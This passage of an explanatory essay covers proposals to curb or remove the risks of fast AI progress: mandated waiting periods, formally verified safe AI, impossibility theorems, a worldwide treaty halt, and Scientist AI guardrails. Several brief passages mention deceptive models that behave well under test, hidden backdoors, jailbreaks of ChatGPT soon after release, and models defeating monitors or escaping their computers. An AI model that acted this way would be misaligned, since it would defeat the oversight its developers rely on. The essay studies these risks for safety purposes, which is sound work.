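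Tech Trenches doubts that these measures matter much. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin in January, so they have only Anthropic's word that the start was postponed. The company also decides which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule, and the boundary can be unclear. A better method for checking the code an AI writes, for example, makes the AI safer to use and also helps it write better software.

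The newsletter accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus would bring legal risk. But it notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. They evidently did not think it very costly, though.

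### A speed limit set by law

Amodei wants Congress to turn the experiment into a rule for every leading developer, with a wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next one.

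The length of the wait sets a maximum on the number of times a year that a new model can join the research.

| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Most handovers possible in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Real numbers would be lower, because training also takes time. A 14-day wait would hardly restrict a company that already needs a month or two for each new model, but a 90-day wait would. The 90-day wait would also rule out a vertical growth curve, which by Ord's proof requires ever shorter cycles.

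Progress could still speed up if each new model brought a larger gain than the last. Companies could also keep improving the tools and instructions around an older model during the wait, or run many more copies of it. An enforceable law would have to define when an improved model counts as a new one, and when a new one "advances the frontier".

The waiting period has an important advantage over the thresholds, because a regulator wouldn't need to estimate whether progress had doubled or how much of the change came from AI. The wait would begin when a company finished training a model, which is much easier to recognise, and it would apply whether or not anyone had noticed an acceleration.

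Amodei's other proposals include mandatory risk assessments and rigorous testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds if their developers had not improved safety and security to match. This would give thresholds legal force, but officials would have the same measurement problems as Anthropic.

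### Objections to a legal limit

Some critics worry more about regulators than about AI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, wrote that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length but never discussed aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects leading companies to shape the rules, because they can afford lawyers, and then to use those rules to keep newcomers out.

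The second worry applies less to the waiting period than to licensing and testing. Amodei would impose the wait on frontier companies, so it wouldn't affect a small firm that doesn't train frontier models. The first worry is harder to answer, because an agency that can extend a company's wait has great power over a valuable product and would have to base its decisions on secret technical evidence.

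Waiting could also let Chinese developers catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose each wait set an American company back by its full length and Chinese developers didn't wait at all. A six-month lead would disappear after two models if each wait lasted 90 days, and a 12-month lead would last for about six models if each wait lasted 60 days. This is close to a worst case, because research with older models would continue during each wait, but it explains why officials who care most about China dislike the idea.

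Commercial competition is also a reason not to rely on promises. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for work with DNA, with the crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, an aircraft whose limitations Boeing hid while trying to catch up with Airbus. Rival scientists may be able to hold back together, but companies with large sums at stake seldom do. A law would at least bind all the American companies.

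Anthropic's rivals showed few signs of waiting in the autumn of 2026. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models, none of which were covered by Anthropic's 14-day rule. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that careful work can solve most problems with today's systems, but criticises Amodei for asserting, without much argument, that the right choices can make the risks of future AI very small. Anthropic defends its place at the frontier as a way to spread good safety practices to other companies. Mowshowitz replies that its presence there also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set the same example from second place.

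Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, and he presents the legislative principles as a minimum. The principles would probably work best in combination. Evaluators with access to a company's usage records could check whether it had kept a new model out of capabilities research for the required time, which no outsider can do now. They could also see the forecasts behind a threshold decision before the company announced it, so the first public notice of an acceleration would no longer depend on what a company chose to tell investors.

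## Methods meant to remove the risk completely

Thresholds and waiting periods lower the risk by giving people more time to find a problem, but a company could still build a model that nobody can control. Complete protection would require a method that works even if forecasters miss a jump in capability and nobody notices an acceleration. The two main candidates are proving mathematically that an AI system can't cause the harm, and not building the system at all.

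Bridge building shows the difference between lowering a risk and removing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, but not to zero. People accept the remaining risk because they can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but they might not get another chance after losing control of a very powerful AI.

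### What a clean test record can show

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This is zero only if failure is certain, so a system with a dangerous flaw that appears only some of the time can pass any number of tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. A car that failed once per million miles on average would manage this about 37% of the time. After such a test, we can be 95% confident only that the car fails less than about three times per million miles. More miles without an intervention would lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

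Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing what triggers it, and a deceptive AI could behave well whenever it recognised a test. A sudden gain makes the problem worse, because the old model's clean record is little evidence about an ability that only the new model has.

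### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose an approach with three parts, which they call guaranteed safe AI. One use they suggest is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a simplified version of this example shows what each part does.

| Part | What it contains | In the DNA synthesiser |
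|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | The machine prints exactly the letters that its control program sends |
| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | No printed sequence contains any 50-letter stretch from a list of dangerous genomes |
| Verifier | A checkable proof, or a limit on the probability of failure | A proof that the control program never sends such a sequence |

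DNA has four letters, so an order 200 letters long has 4^200, or about 10^120, possible sequences. Nobody could test them all, but a short proof can cover every one. Each order contains 151 overlapping stretches of 50 letters. The program checks each stretch against the list in turn and cancels the order if it finds a match. At the start it has checked nothing, so no stretch it has checked is on the list. If that is true after some number of checks, it is still true after the next, because a match would have cancelled the order. It is therefore true after all 151 checks, and the machine prints only then.

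Within the world model, the chance of printing a listed stretch is now exactly zero, whoever or whatever placed the order. An AI far more capable than anyone expected would face the same check, which is why proof appeals to people who distrust forecasts.

Most settings are too uncertain for a proof of zero risk, so guaranteed safe AI also allows a proven limit on the probability of harm. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues show that the system should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

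(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million, this guarantees 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. A system that acts continuously for years would need an extremely accurate world model.

### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious plan in *Provably safe systems*. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Powerful chips would check the proofs and run only programs with valid ones. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would have similar checks, so an attacker who got past one would still have to get past the others.

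The plan depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as people kept control of the checker. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. If each symbol has two possible values, a 100-symbol proof has about 10^30 candidates, while two separate 50-symbol proofs have only about 2 × 10^15 in total.

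They also argue that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a capable adversary might find. In principle this is right for a computer with a finite number of states, because checking every state would be a proof. But that proof could be too long for anyone to produce, so a system can be safe even if nobody can prove it.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final programs to be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Someone would have to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that did this for a network that had learned to add. The method produced Python code, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Extracting everything a large language model knows would be far harder.

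Some of that knowledge might be impossible to extract. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a physicist could program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the exact image processing they use to recognise their mother. An AI restricted to code it can verify might likewise lose abilities, and a company that accepted this loss would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't.

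The plan doesn't depend on predicting when a dangerous model will arrive, because the hardware would stop it whether or not anyone expected it. But people would have to identify the harms and install the checks before the jump in capability. Powerful chips that companies had already bought without the checks would still offer a way around them.

### Specifying harm

The synthesiser's specification is precise because it uses a list. If an AI designed a new pathogen that shared no 50-letter stretch with anything on the list, the machine would print it, and the proof would still be valid. A rule against printing anything harmful would prevent this, but nobody knows how to write that rule in mathematics.

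Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of defining harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may match people's judgement of harm in ordinary use, but a capable AI trying to keep complaints low could find ways to do so that leave people worse off.

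Dalrymple and colleagues reply mainly that many valuable specifications don't require a definition of harm. Engineers can specify that a computer admits nobody without valid credentials, or that a car avoids collisions, even if they can't define exactly what its camera should recognise as a pedestrian. AI could also help people improve a specification by finding cases where two versions of it conflict. They add that most other safety methods also require people to state what an AI should aim for, so abandoning proof would not avoid the problem.

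These replies work best for narrow dangers. A runaway loop might be one, because people can limit the computing it uses without defining every harm it could cause. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that provably stop working after a set time, outside a set area or on a remote command. Such chips could stop a loop that nobody understood, if the time limit ran out or somebody sent the command soon enough.

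### A proof holds only for its world model

Customers could also get around the synthesiser's safeguards by ordering 49-letter pieces and joining them at home. The world model covers what the machine prints but not what people do afterwards. Engineers could extend the model to cover this, but then they would have to describe chemistry, laboratories and people.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

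Biology is harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the advances in biology needed to prove arbitrary DNA harmless to a thousand years of progress.

A commenter on the *Limitations* essay replied that this objection applies to a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues need, because proving that a synthesiser can't print known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is a good defence of the narrow machine, but such a proof would not cover unknown pathogens, which a sudden gain in AI's biological skill might produce.

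Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world well, in which case people could build accurate world models too. The kind of ultraintelligent machine I. J. Good described would certainly be able to model the world well. But a model good enough to plan one successful attack may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every possible plan.

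Learning a model from data could make the task easier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learn world models with measurable errors. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe. An error in what the system observes or remembers can still lead to a dangerous decision.

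Finally, somebody has to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. It could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This would help, but the *Limitations* essay argues that such guarantees would still need intensive, continuous physical inspection.

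### What a proof of 17 million lines changes

In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof was far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the checking depends on a small piece of code called the kernel. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

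The objection that safety proofs would be too long or too difficult to produce is now much weaker. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro could only point to trends suggesting that AI would soon find such proofs, and they described the human effort to verify a single operating system as gargantuan. AI has now produced an enormous proof that solves a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859, and people who couldn't follow the proof confirmed it within a day.

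The proof of the Riemann hypothesis barely weakens the other objections. Lean's community certified the statement of the hypothesis as well as the proof, and both checks mattered because a flawless proof of a wrongly translated statement would have settled nothing. Mathematicians had long agreed on what the hypothesis means, but there is no agreed mathematical statement that an AI will leave people unharmed. The proof also needed no measurements of the physical world. The *Limitations* essay had predicted that AI would help much more with proving than with modelling or specifying.

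The largest public project in this field, Safeguarded AI, has changed course for related reasons. The programme, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, admitted that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for writing proofs because general models would soon be able to do much of that work.

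By May 2026, Ammann had also concluded in *Safeguarded AI* that countries were less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be released only through verified gatekeepers. The programme now concentrates first on cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

There is good evidence that narrow proofs work. Ammann cites an American military project in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects testing whether AI can help extend such proofs to widely used software and hardware. Success would make it harder for an AI to escape its computer or break into others,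 but it wouldn't show that the AI itself was safe.

### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers believe that complete safety is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their case on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

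The argument starts by imagining a perfect safety checker, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program R would harm people when given input D. Now take any program T and input I, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, do something that harms people.

The proof treats T as isolated from the outside world, so running T is harmless and the new program causes harm only if T stops. Checking whether the new program is harmful would therefore also show whether T stops. A perfect checker could do this for every T and I, but Turing proved that no program can, so a perfect checker can't exist.

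The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that must be right about every possible program. An engineer needs an answer for only one program and can choose which program to build. The synthesiser's control program makes 151 comparisons and stops, so the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from checking it. A checker can also be designed to approve a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never approve a harmful one.

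A problem that no general method can solve may still be solvable in particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. Busy beavers are the small programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify them all. When the paper was written, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved, and the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases of that size with a machine-checked proof and confirmed the record.

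Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as train-scheduling software, but argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. Restricting it, they say, would make it useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. This loss of usefulness is a serious concern, but their proof doesn't establish it. Tegmark and Omohundro would have an AI supply a proof with each program or action, which a simple verified gate can check without predicting everything the AI might do. How much useful work could pass such a gate is an open question, and it can't be settled by appeal to the halting problem.

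Newer theorems describe this drawback more precisely. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. It shows that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every case that obeys the rules once cases become complex enough. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. These results mean that a cautious gatekeeper will reject some safe systems, but it need not approve dangerous ones.

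*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and claims that even a safe system could never be proved safe. Part of its argument is a warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might stop being relevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely reliable under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. The rest of the paper's argument is an intuition that nobody can prove anything interesting about a sufficiently complex system, which is much weaker support than a theorem would be.

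Alfonseca and colleagues also use their reasoning to suggest that people may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. A limit on judging every possible program doesn't prevent METR from testing a particular model. Poor tests, secrecy and a shortage of hard tasks are more practical reasons why people might miss such a machine.

### A worldwide halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Developers grow an AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what it will end up wanting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have goals incompatible with human survival and to be capable of achieving them. They also think nobody would survive the first failure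 with a system this powerful, so engineers couldn't learn from it as they usually do.

The argument Yudkowsky and Soares make requires little foresight about timing. They claim to know where AI development leads, but not how long it will take or which model will be the dangerous one, so they want to stop well before that point. Much depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If progress is as gradual as Paul Christiano expected in 2018, developers may be able to correct an AI's goals while mistakes are still survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the decisive step will be too different from everything before it for those lessons to apply.

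Their institute has published draft treaties for a halt. A November 2025 version would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

The two limits work together. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, someone who hid some chips would need this long to reach the banned level:

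| Hidden H100 chips | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 100 | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

Inspectors could miss a few dozen chips without much immediate danger, but missing a thousand would be serious. Large clusters are easier to find than small ones because they use a lot of electricity. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory. They could also compare power use with declared work and protect whistleblowers.

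If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run of 10^24 operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, but hidden research is harder for inspectors to detect. A small secret project might not benefit much, though, since most of the efficiency gains that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in past innovations depended on large scale. Limits on training also wouldn't stop people from improving the tools around existing models.

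Enforcement is the largest obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares think countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort, even in a country that hasn't joined the treaty. Critics reply that such an attack could start a war, perhaps between nuclear powers, over a danger that many governments don't believe in. The United States and China would both have to join the treaty, and in the autumn of 2026 neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping supported even slowing AI development.

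A halt would also postpone AI's benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures by years or decades, so people who might have lived would die during a long halt. They also warn that a government could misuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favours. They don't call for a complete halt, but they want governments to prepare ways of checking compliance with future agreements and of pausing particular AI research work in data centres, because there may be no time to develop them once an explosion has begun.

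A halt would remove the risk from unbuilt systems for as long as everyone obeyed it. Over time, though, it would only lower the risk, because it could collapse. If a treaty had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 45% chance of collapsing within 30 years. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a halt mainly provides time, which they hope people could use to find a safer route, perhaps by first making humans more intelligent. A halt also depends on the world stopping before it reaches the dangerous level. A low limit allows for uncertainty about where danger begins, but it would not help if an existing model had already passed that level.

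### Scientist AI and layers of protection

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to keep much of AI's usefulness while removing its motive to cause harm. His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Researchers could question it directly. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is too high.

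The estimate would combine many possible theories of the world, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory)

If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory weighted at 90%, and a 50% chance under another weighted at 10%, the combined estimate is about 5%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, but a system that used only the more heavily weighted theory would allow it.

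Considering every possible theory exactly would take far too much computing. Dalrymple and colleagues expect approximate versions to improve as they get more computing power, and to be safer if people can inspect the theories. The result is still only an estimate of the risk, and it could be far too low if every theory the system considers leaves out a new danger. With Scientist AI, people therefore don't have to foresee each danger, but the AI must have a roughly correct explanation of it before the agent acts. Scientist AI also wouldn't stop someone from building an agent without a guardrail, or from turning the Scientist AI itself into an agent by connecting it to tools and repeatedly asking it what to do next.

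Because each safeguard can fail, developers usually combine several. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this too, with proof as one of the protections. If three safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action only one time in a million. But a single cause, such as a stolen password or a flaw that three AI monitors share, could defeat all of them. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the overall failure rate is about a thousand times higher.

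A sudden capability gain could make several layers of safeguards fail at once, because a model that is much better at deception or hacking than its developers expected might defeat every safeguard they had tested on its predecessor. Layered safeguards therefore rely on foresight more than they seem to. People still have to anticipate roughly how capable the next model will be, even though they don't have to predict which safeguard will fail.

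Dalrymple and colleagues suggest safeguards that reduce this dependence. A monitor can compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two disagree. Developers can also approve an AI for only a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they verify it again. People then don't have to notice a problem for the system to stop, though it can still do damage before the period ends.
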